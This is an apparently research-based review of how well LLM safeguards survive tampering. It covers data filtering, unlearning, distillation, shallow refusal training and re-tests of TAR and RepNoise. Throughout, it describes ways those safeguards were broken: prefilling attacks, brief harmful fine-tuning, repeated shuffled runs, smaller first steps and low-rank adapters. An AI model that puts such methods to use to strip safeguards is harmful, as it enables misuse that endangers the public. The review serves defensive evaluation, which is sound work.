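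How much this matters depends on what is available to read. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool can find a published abstract without the model's help. The remaining worry is that a model could explain and combine papers its user couldn't follow. Questions with the answer in the accompanying text don't measure this ability.

The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods by having a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with wrong information and mixing the results into the annealing data. This slightly slowed attacks on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology writing helped the models guess, even though its content was wrong.

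Filtering seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Other groups had removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two models with 1.7 billion weights each, one filtered in this way and one not. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and much easier to push into harmful behavior with examples in the prompt. They speculate that filtering works against knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, but fails against propensities such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which need no particular facts. Casper and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in 2026, add that filtering out an entire scientific field seems to give durable results, but filtering out a niche topic within one does not.

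The main results also come from a narrow setting. The models had not been trained as chatbots, and the researchers tested them on one proxy for one danger. Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge, scoring 43% on the multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model of similar size, scored 65%.

### How large the advantage is

In other studies, filtering also outlasts unlearning, but the margins differ widely. Several compare filtering with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes a model's activations on dangerous text towards a random direction. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured how much fine-tuning on the removed subject a model needed to match an unfiltered one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) made a similar measurement on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and compared removing whole documents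 with removing individual tokens.

| Study | Filtering compared with | Fine-tuning needed to undo filtering |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Circuit breaking | More than 10 times as much; not undone at 305 million tokens |
| *Beyond Data Filtering*, strict filter | RMU | 7 times as much (92 million tokens against 13 million) |
| *Shaping capabilities*, whole documents | RMU | 1.5 times as much |
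| *Shaping capabilities*, single tokens | RMU | 13 times as much |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies differ in model size, attack data and the subject removed, and *Deep Ignorance* scores exam answers while the other two measure how well the model predicts text. But within one study, at one model size, the advantage ranged from 1.5 to 13 depending on how the developers filtered. Knowing only that developers filtered the data is therefore a weak basis for predicting durability. Scores for the models released with *Deep Ignorance* also differed by filter before any attack. With a filter that EleutherAI labels "extra weak", they were 38.0% on multiple choice and 29.4% on cloze, compared with 35.4% and 24.4% for the strong filter.

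*DETER* (2026) combined filtering with training that suppresses the dangerous subject during pretraining. The resulting models were substantially harder to teach the subject afterwards than models with filtering alone or with RMU, and they lost little of their other ability.

### Distillation and the starting weights

The filtered and circuit-broken models differed in both their training histories and their answers, so a sceptic could still hope to tell durable models from fragile ones by asking better questions. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed most of the difference in answers through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token.

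Researchers trained one small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained two student models to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, one starting with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both students learned to match those outputs almost perfectly.

The researchers then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that had started as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen any Korean. A second experiment gave the same result with arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

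The two students gave nearly the same answers on the kind of text they had learned to copy, and differed only in the weights they started from. They are a trained counterpart to the two-weight example, in which models with the same outputs responded differently to the same attack. Because the match was approximate and covered only text like the training text, a reviewer might still have told the students apart with a very well-chosen question, but an ordinary question set would have provided little evidence of a difference.

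The result also suggests a way to make unlearning last. A developer who has no perfectly filtered teacher can apply an ordinary unlearning method to a finished model and distil the result into a fresh network. This student copies the unlearned model's behaviour without inheriting the knowledge hidden in that model's weights. When Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, every student relearned much more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, distillation helped less with RMU, which had cut accuracy on the skills to be kept to 62%, compared with 80% for the best method.

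Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it by distillation. They set the student's starting weights to

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (the unlearned model as it was) to 1 (nothing of it left). A larger α made the model more durable and the repair longer. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training text, whereas a filter has to judge every document. Defences built to resist tampering from the start, RepNoise among them, lost much more ground under long attacks.

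The evidence on realistic knowledge is weaker. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and set α to only 0.25. The method slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about five points, and other methods balanced durability and general ability about as well. They attributed this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. A developer with the full data and more computing power might do better, but they did not show this.

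### What a reviewer would have needed

A reviewer with the weights of the models in *Deep Ignorance* and permission to fine-tune them could have used the WikiText test to tell the durable models from the fragile ones, without knowing how they were trained. The test needs no dangerous data or expertise in biology, and most university groups could afford to run it on models of this size. A reviewer who could only query the models would have favoured the wrong one. On this evidence, a reviewer who has to choose between fine-tuning access and a description of the training should choose fine-tuning access.

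Knowing how the model was trained is more useful for deciding which further tests to run. A reviewer who knows that the developer relied on data filtering would think to check whether the model answers well with a relevant paper in its prompt, which can't be inferred from a fine-tuning curve. It can also help a reviewer choose between short and long attacks. That would have saved little computing time here, since even the full attack took only 17 hours on two processors, but it would save more with a model a hundred times larger.

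Test results are least able to replace knowledge of how a model was trained when a reviewer has to predict what happens beyond the tests. At 10,000 steps the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, but a reviewer might have to say what would happen at 100,000. The curve alone can't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or the attack used poor settings, as with the large steps in the two-weight example. If the reviewer has reason to believe that the developer filtered out the subject, the first explanation becomes much more likely. The main concern is then how much good text on the subject an attacker can get, rather than how much computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect such text to be the bottleneck, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure includes writing the exam questions, which an attacker would not need, and they acknowledge that nobody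 has measured how the effort of collecting data relates to the success of an attack.

Even that limited conclusion requires a fairly detailed training recipe. "Unlearning" accurately describes both a model whose dangerous knowledge a short training run will restore and a model that the developer went on to distil into new weights. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs at least a description of the pipeline that gives the order of the stages. The reviewer sometimes needs the hyperparameters too, because the value of α also matters when the damage is partial.

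Model size adds another uncertainty. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering's lead over RMU grows as models get larger. It also found that, whichever method the developer used, attackers need less fine-tuning data relative to pretraining computation when the model is larger. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, the few documents a filter misses would matter more in a frontier model than they did at 6.9 billion weights, and a reviewer would want to know the filter's miss rate as well as its design.

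## Experiments on the data and depth of refusal training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model doesn't need to teach it anything, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes a model trained on filtered data has to teach it the missing knowledge.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how quickly fine-tuning can remove refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Six steps are too few to teach a model much about explosives, so it must have had most of that knowledge already.

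### Refusals in the first few tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the request and on the tokens already written. If x is the request and h a harmful answer whose first token is h₁, the probability that the model writes h is

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make this product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second factor stays at 1. The model would then complete the harmful answer every time somebody supplied its first token. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly takes this shortcut, and they call the result shallow alignment.

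Their evidence comes partly from comparing the chat model with its base model, which Meta had pretrained but not yet taught to refuse. On harmful answers, the two models' predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. A few words were also enough to make the base model look safe. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", because text that opens with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

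The same technique works in reverse, where it is called a prefilling attack. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already written, the chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, doesn't supply such examples either, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. In the six-step attack, the training signal was also strongest at the first few tokens, where the model's predictions changed most.

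A reviewer can find this weakness without knowing how the model was trained, if the interface lets them write the start of the model's answer. Passing this test is less informative than failing it, because a developer can train a model to pass.

### Deeper refusals

Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a mix of these examples and ordinary requests. The success rate of the five-token prefilling attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of the 40-token attack from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model lost little of its general usefulness, and its refusals held up better after harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke them, although in several cases less completely than before.

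Deeper refusal training can therefore protect a model much more against prefilling than against fine-tuning. A reviewer who tested only prefilling would rate the retrained model far above the original, which would be right for prefilling attacks but too optimistic for fine-tuning.

The researchers had more success against fine-tuning when they controlled the fine-tuning itself, adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions at the first five tokens. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A company that sells fine-tuning could apply the penalty to every customer's job, but the penalty offers no protection once the weights are public.

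Later work has shown that the depth of refusals depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Over the first 128 tokens of 200 rejected answers, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between positions 20 and 100, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged schedule and 3.3 with the standard method. Two developers who both report "preference training" may therefore have produced refusals of quite different depth. The paper connects the extra depth with resistance to prefilling, but the results of Qi and colleagues are a reason not to assume it also protects against harmful fine-tuning.

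*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that although a model's behaviour may be safe only at the start of an answer, its internal recognition of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer goes on. This signal is hard to read in the answer's own tokens. The researchers detect it by inserting, partway through the answer, the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and examining the model's activations there. Only a reviewer with white-box access can make that measurement, and a defence built on it would depend on whoever runs the model to insert the markers.

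The fragility extends beyond the Llama 2 generation. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, and searched over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, so an attack that left a model too damaged to be useful did not count as a success. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

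Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with versions that had gone through later training, which includes refusal training. The two may differ in how well they resist tampering, but the difference ran in opposite directions for Llama 3 and for Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A reviewer who knew only that a model had had safety training would not know which way to adjust an estimate of its resistance to tampering. The reversal is hard for outsiders to explain because the details of Qwen's safety training are not public.

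### Choosing safety data by similarity

The safety data used in training might also affect how durable a safeguard is. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Lei Hsiung and colleagues varied that data and kept the rest of the training the same. They started from the Llama-2-7B base model and trained it on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. They made the safety examples by pairing 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection, with Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses.

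They then measured how closely each safety example resembled the data for a later fine-tuning job. For an example z, let f(z) be the model's final activations at the last token of the response. The researchers computed f with a version of the model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. If D is the fine-tuning dataset, a safety example z′ scores

$$s(z')=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\cos\big(f(z),f(z')\big)$$

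The researchers ranked the safety examples by this score and built one dataset from the top of the list, one from the bottom and one at random, each with either 1,000 or 5,000 examples. There were only 7,774 examples in total, so the top 5,000 and the bottom 5,000 share at least 2,226, and the larger datasets can't differ as much as their labels suggest.

Each model was then fine-tuned further. Two of the datasets were ordinary. Alpaca has 52,000 general instructions and answers, and SAMSum has 16,000 chat conversations and their summaries. "Pure Bad" was the set of 100 harmful requests and answers that Qi and colleagues also used. "List" was 100 harmless requests for lists, such as tips for staying healthy. An automatic classifier measured what share of the models' answers to a set of harmful prompts were unsafe.

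The table gives that share for the models with 5,000 safety examples. The starting figures for high and low similarity are averages, because each fine-tuning dataset has its own most and least similar examples.

| | High similarity | Random | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.00% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| After Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| After Alpaca with safety examples mixed in | 27.67% | 23.00% | 17.33% |
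| After Alpaca with safety examples tied to a secret trigger | 14.67% | 8.67% | 5.67% |
| After Pure Bad | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% |

Before fine-tuning, the models are practically indistinguishable on this test. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, they fall into the order that Hsiung and colleagues predicted. The researchers suggest that a safeguard trained on a narrow range of examples breaks down when later training covers the same range.

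The effect of similarity is modest, though. Training on Alpaca raised the harmful share by 33 points even for the low-similarity model, and high similarity added about five more. A reviewer who knew only that the safety data was dissimilar to Alpaca might wrongly expect the safeguard to hold.

Two results don't fit the pattern. After fine-tuning on Pure Bad, the low-similarity model did worst, by about three points. Among models trained with 1,000 safety examples, the one given random examples did worst after fine-tuning on Alpaca, at 56.33%, compared with 48.33% for high similarity and 45.33% for low. It was no safer than a model trained with no safety examples, which scored 55.33%.

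### Whether the gaps exceed noise

The test prompts come from HEx-PHI, the benchmark that Qi and colleagues used. They describe it as 330 requests, but the published percentages fit a total of 300. A score of 23.00%, for example, is 69 out of 300, and no whole number out of 330 gives that percentage.

With 300 prompts, the gap between high and low similarity after Alpaca comes to 15 answers. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

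$$\sqrt{\frac{0.447\times 0.553+0.397\times 0.603}{300}}\approx 0.040$$

The 95% range for the five-point gap then runs from about −3 to +13 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The gap is 10.3 points with safety examples mixed in (range about 4 to 17) and 9 points with the secret trigger (range about 4 to 14), and both are larger than sampling noise would explain. The three-point reversal under Pure Bad is well within sampling noise. The eight-point gap between random and high-similarity data at 1,000 examples is borderline, even though it is larger than the five-point gap in the main comparison.

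This calculation is rough and could err in either direction. Every model answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more sensitive. The five-point gap would pass the usual test of significance if the high- and low-similarity models got different verdicts on fewer than 59 of the 300 prompts, but the published totals don't show whether they did.

However, each figure appears to come from a single training run. When Qi and colleagues ran a similar experiment three times, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, the results had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs would typically differ by three or four points even if there were no real effect. Some of the variation in the similarity study looks larger. On Gemma-2-9B, the version with 1,000 random safety examples scored 52.67% after fine-tuning on Pure Bad, while the version with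 5,000 scored 86.33%. It's hard to see why five times as much safety data would make a model's safeguards so much weaker.

The better evidence for the claim is the consistent direction of the gaps. Hsiung and colleagues compared high with low similarity on four models without any added defence, using four fine-tuning datasets and two sizes of safety data. The low-similarity model was safer in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they share the prompts and the pool of safety examples, but chance alone is unlikely to explain this result.

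### Larger models and other families

Low-similarity data did better in all 24 comparisons on the other three models (Llama-2-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B), sometimes by a wide margin. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, Gemma-2-2B scored 88.33% with 1,000 high-similarity safety examples and 68.33% with 1,000 low-similarity ones, where a lower score is better.

However, these models were not equally safe before further fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, Llama-2-13B initially gave harmful answers to 16.67% of the prompts if its safety data was high-similarity and 10.33% if it was low-similarity, so part of the gap after fine-tuning may have existed before it. The next table averages the gap over the four fine-tuning datasets, to the nearest percentage point.

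| Model | Safety examples | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5,000 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,000 | 2 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 | 7 | 3 |

The gap shrank in three of the eight rows, but over all eight it grew from about 4.5 points to about 6. Low-similarity data seems to produce safer models after fine-tuning, but outside Llama-2-7B much of the advantage already existed before fine-tuning, when a reviewer could have found it by questioning the model. The evidence that similarity weakens a safeguard specifically during fine-tuning comes mainly from Llama-2-7B, and is strongest in the runs that mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Those runs apply to fine-tuning services rather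 than to open weights.

### Whether to keep safety data secret

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that developers should keep their safety data confidential. An attacker who had that data could do more damage with harmless-looking fine-tuning examples by choosing ones that resemble it.

They did not test such an attacker. They kept the fine-tuning data fixed and varied the safety data, whereas an attacker would face a fixed safeguard and choose the fine-tuning data. Their results suggest that anyone with the weights would not need the safety data. Pure Bad took about three minutes to run and brought the model trained on all 7,774 safety examples to 64.00%. The List attack brought it to 69.67% using only harmless requests. The researchers had found these by clustering Alpaca, without reference to the safety data.

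Keeping safety data secret is more useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and screens what customers upload. An attacker needs examples that pass the screen, and might choose them better with access to that data. But the attacker may be able to approximate the data. Hsiung and colleagues built their own safety dataset by collecting a chat model's answers to public prompts, and an attacker could do the same with any model that answers questions. It is unknown how closely such a copy would match a developer's real data.

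Secrecy about training also hinders researchers who test safeguards. Hsiung and colleagues had to build an imitation of Llama 2's safety training because the original pipeline was not public, which made it hard to study how durable current safeguards are. For the same reason, Qi and colleagues could not deepen the model's refusals from the beginning and had to retrain the finished chat model instead. Neither group could say how Llama 2's actual safety data had affected its safeguard.

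The argument for secrecy applies only to publication. A developer could still show the data to a reviewer in confidence, as proposals for graded disclosure allow. The reviewer may not need to read the data, because the developer could compute its similarity scores with datasets that customers are likely to use and share only those scores. Hsiung and colleagues propose much the same calculation for fine-tuning services, which could use it to turn down risky jobs or send them to a less vulnerable model.

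The reviewer would have to trust the developer's calculation of the scores, which would give at best a rough order for trying the datasets. The scores would not show the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning, which for Llama-2-7B and Alpaca was around 40% regardless of similarity. To measure that share, the reviewer has to fine-tune the model and test it again.

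## Re-tests of published tamper-resistant safeguards

In 2024, two research groups released models with safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, and each reported that its safeguard withstood most of the group's own attacks. A third group then broke both safeguards, partly by rerunning the developers' attacks. All three groups published their code, so an outsider can work out what the third group needed to know for each finding.

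### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presents a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Its developers used it mainly to restrict knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They divided their training text into a forget set on the dangerous subject and a retain set that the model should continue to handle well.

The initial safeguard, called random mapping, assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model until its activations on the forget set point towards those vectors. This lowered the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, where guessing would score 25%. But a range of fine-tuning attacks brought the average score back up to 61.6%.

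The second stage trains the model against simulated attacks. Each of its 750 rounds goes roughly as follows:

1. The program copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, it measures how far the copy has recovered, using dangerous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while limiting the damage to the model's other abilities.
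4. It discards the copy and starts again from the adjusted weights.

Written as a formula, the developers look for weights that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where a(θ) is again the model after attack a, A_train is the set of simulated attacks, and the two λs set how much each aim counts. The retain loss is

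$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

for text x from the retain set. L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and the second term keeps its activations h_θ close to the earlier model's activations h₀.

The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is the negative entropy of the attacked copy's predictions. Entropy is highest when the copy gives every next token the same probability, so minimising this loss leaves the attacker with a model that can only guess at dangerous text. The developers had also tried raising the attacker's loss, but the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker recovered afterwards. With entropy, the model eventually blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

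It may not be feasible to trace exactly how the result of 64 training steps depends on a large model's starting weights. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. It computes which change would hinder the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

The formula averages over attacks the developers chose, whereas a reviewer wants to know the worst score over every attack within the budget. For biology, the developers simulated six attacks, using three arrangements of training text at two learning rates each. One arrangement used the retain set as well as the forget set. Attacks of that type raised the score to 58.7% when the developers left the arrangement out of training, but only to 29.7% when they included it. The developers reasonably present this as evidence that they can patch particular weaknesses, but it also means that protection can depend heavily on whether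 they thought of an attack in advance. Real attacks also took longer to make progress as the developers lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64.

The protected model averaged 35.2% on the biology questions over 26 test attacks, compared with 64.9% for RMU. The protected model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, in which attacks run for 500 steps by default. The earlier version, which the re-testers quote, described 28 attacks and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

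### RepNoise

Domenic Rosati and colleagues published RepNoise, short for representation noising, in the same year. It changes Llama-2-7B-Chat by minimising

$$L_{\text{retain}}-\alpha L_{\text{forget}}+\beta L_{\text{noise}}$$

The first two terms keep the model good at predicting ordinary text and make it worse at predicting harmful answers. The third pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defence.

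### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested published safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the released models and code and only the kinds of attack that each developer had claimed to resist. Their first change was simply to run every attack five times, shuffling the fine-tuning examples into a different order each time.

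They repeated three attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third raised the model's biology score from about 25% to about 45%. In its best of five runs, each attack raised the score above 60%, not far below that of the unprotected model. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so the developers had reported their results accurately but had not seen how much the results could vary.

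RepNoise failed in the same way. The original code did not shuffle the examples and always chose the model's most likely next token, so every run gave the same result. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of five runs with shuffling was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model.

A single run is poor evidence that a safeguard will hold, because an attacker can try several orderings and keep the best result. Suppose an attack succeeds with 40% of possible orderings. A developer who runs it once has a 60% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who runs it five times, with a random ordering each time, has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of failing in all five runs.

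Qi and colleagues then replaced the developers' training code with the standard trainer from Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used software for open models. Attacks on both models became more reliable. RepNoise's code had also counted the model's errors on padding, the blank tokens that fill out short examples, so part of the simulated attacker's training had gone into predicting blanks.

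The re-testers exposed one weakness without fine-tuning. The first TAR model for biology scored 24.0% in the usual question format. Adding the marker that normally opens a text raised its score to 39.8%. When the re-testers put the questions in the model's chat format and had people or GPT-4o extract the answers from its replies, it scored above 45%. A black-box reviewer who varied the question format could have found this weakness.

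TAR's developers traced the problem to their retain set, which contained a good deal of material from the forget set, so they had been training the model to keep some of what they wanted to remove. They cleaned the data and released a second version, whose score no longer rose with the chat format.

The second version, however, often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. The re-testers measured this using perplexity, a score of how poorly another language model predicts a text, which is higher for garbled writing. Perplexity was 3.8 for the unprotected model's answers to basic biology questions, 5.0 for the first TAR model's and 16.4 for the second's. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.4% in the unprotected model to 4.8% in the second version, and compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. The developers had judged general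 ability by multiple-choice questions, on which the model still scored about 55%.

### Why some attacks had failed

To see why TAR stopped some attacks, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss at each training step. In the attacks that often failed, the gradients were enormous at the start and the loss rose sharply within a few steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that this caused large, unintended changes to the weights that broke the model, much as oversized steps did in the two-weight example.

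The researchers re-testing TAR then began the attack with smaller steps. The loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the model recovered most of its biology score every time, with almost no extra computation. TAR's developers had chosen the entropy loss partly because the alternative disrupted only the start of an attack. The re-test suggests that the released model's protection still depended largely on the attack's first steps.

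This finding required white-box access, because a reviewer who received only the fine-tuned model would have seen that some runs failed but not why. It didn't require TAR's recipe, although a reviewer who had read the recipe would have thought of the same test. All six simulated attacks it lists began at full step size and changed all the weights, so it was obvious to try starting with smaller steps or training low-rank adapters instead. The developers had tried adapters themselves and found that they largely broke the safeguard.

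But the list would have been a poor guide to what was safe. The attack that the developers reported at about 45% used the same data, learning rate, batch size and abrupt start as one of the simulated attacks, but ran for 1,000 steps instead of 64.

### Whether the methods removed anything

Both groups of developers described their methods as removing or unlearning harmful information. Qi and colleagues tested this claim by fine-tuning the models on text that shouldn't contain the information, much as O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking.

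Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on either of two sets of 100 harmless questions and answers largely restored its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text from the retain set largely restored its biology score. To repeat this exact TAR test, a reviewer would need to know which text the developers had put in the retain set, but could run a similar test with any unrelated text.

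The evidence is stronger for RepNoise, because 100 harmless examples can hardly have taught the model much about harmful subjects. The part of TAR's retain set that the re-testers used had over 42,000 passages, taken from biology-related text that a language model had sorted by whether each passage concerned cellular biology. Some of these passages could still have helped with questions about viruses, in which case part of the recovery was new learning. TAR's developers also fine-tuned their model on economics texts, and its biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, they used a tenth of the re-test's learning rate, so this result doesn't settle whether part of the recovery was new learning.

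The word "unlearning" would have misled a reviewer who relied on it, because it suggests a model that lacks the knowledge, like those trained on filtered data. Early results supported that reading, since TAR's model scored near chance and seemed to withstand hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Only further attacks showed that much of the knowledge was probably still there.

### Errors that the developers had missed

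The published work had another mistake besides the contaminated retain set. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's code could ignore the random seeds that its developers had set for shuffling. The developers then found that their test attacks had used only data orderings that the safeguard had already been trained against. With proper shuffling, they found that the safeguard still held for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but at 1,000 steps the results varied, and the revised paper narrows its claim accordingly.

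In RepNoise's evaluation, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. Training on those questions could have made the defence look stronger than it was, but fine-tuning on them could also have helped the attacker.

An honest written description of either method would have omitted these errors because the developers didn't know about them. Finding them required the datasets and code, the most detailed of the four levels of disclosure. This is a good argument for full disclosure, and a reason not to assume a training recipe is accurate even when the developer is trustworthy.

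Another problem was that TAR's main result in biology was an average over 28 test attacks, 20 of which were variants of the same fine-tuning approach on one dataset. Some of the simulated attacks also drew on that dataset. Only two of the 28 used low-rank adapters, the most effective attack. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two brought it to 65%, the average would be about 28%, which looks like almost complete protection, but an attacker would use one of the two that worked. The revised list has 26 attacks, and 20 of them still use the same dataset.

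### What each finding required

The next table separates access to the model from knowledge of how its developers had trained and tested it.

| Finding | Access to the model | Knowledge of training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| A different question format raised the first TAR model's score | Queries | None |
| Repeated runs broke both safeguards | Fine-tuning | Attack data and settings |
| Smaller first steps broke TAR reliably | Fine-tuning, with a view of losses and gradients | None essential, though the simulated attacks pointed the same way |
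| 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise | Fine-tuning | Only the claim that it removed information |
| Retained text restored TAR's biology score | Fine-tuning | Contents of the retain set |
| 20 of 28 attacks shared one dataset | None | List of test attacks |
| Test questions overlapped with training data | None | Both datasets |
| Test attacks repeated orderings from training | None | Code and shuffling records |

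Breaking these safeguards mainly required fine-tuning access. A reviewer who knew nothing about TAR or RepNoise could probably have broken both by running a standard attack several times with good software. This is not certain, because the repeated attacks used the developers' own data. For TAR, that was the forget set, and a reviewer without it would have had to find other text on the subject.

The training recipe was more useful for explaining the results and judging the original claims. Without it, a reviewer could have seen the first TAR model's score jump with the chat format but not known that contaminated data was the cause. They also could not have known that a series of failed attacks was little evidence that the safeguard would hold under new orderings.

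Qi and colleagues accept that a claim about a safeguard can be useful even if the safeguard can't withstand every attack. They compare safeguards to burglary-resistant safes, which can earn a rating for withstanding an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard's rating would also have to specify the tools and the time, and TAR's revised claim of 500 steps is closer to this than the original 5,000. Qi and colleagues also recommend repeating each attack and reporting the worst result.

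### Later defences on a common test

TamperBench, the 2026 test suite from Hossain and colleagues, follows much of this advice by searching over each attack's settings and reporting the worst result. It tests 21 models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defenses such as TAR and circuit breaking.

TAR did best of the five defences against the worst attack, lowering the highest harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before tampering, the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on a demanding general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking, kept the model's general ability and reduced the harm from benign fine-tuning, but its harmfulness score under malicious attacks averaged 0.85, the same as with no defence.

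The most damaging kind of attack averaged 0.84 across the models. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with low-rank adapters. A reviewer who doesn't know how a developer trained a model to refuse can therefore come close to the worst known result with a standard attack, if they search over its settings.

Training method predicted little about how the models ranked. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights all had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90, so there was almost no difference to predict. Meta's instruction-trained models scored higher than their base versions, seemingly because they wrote better answers, since both refused about equally often. That difference is closer to a difference in general ability than in safeguard strength.

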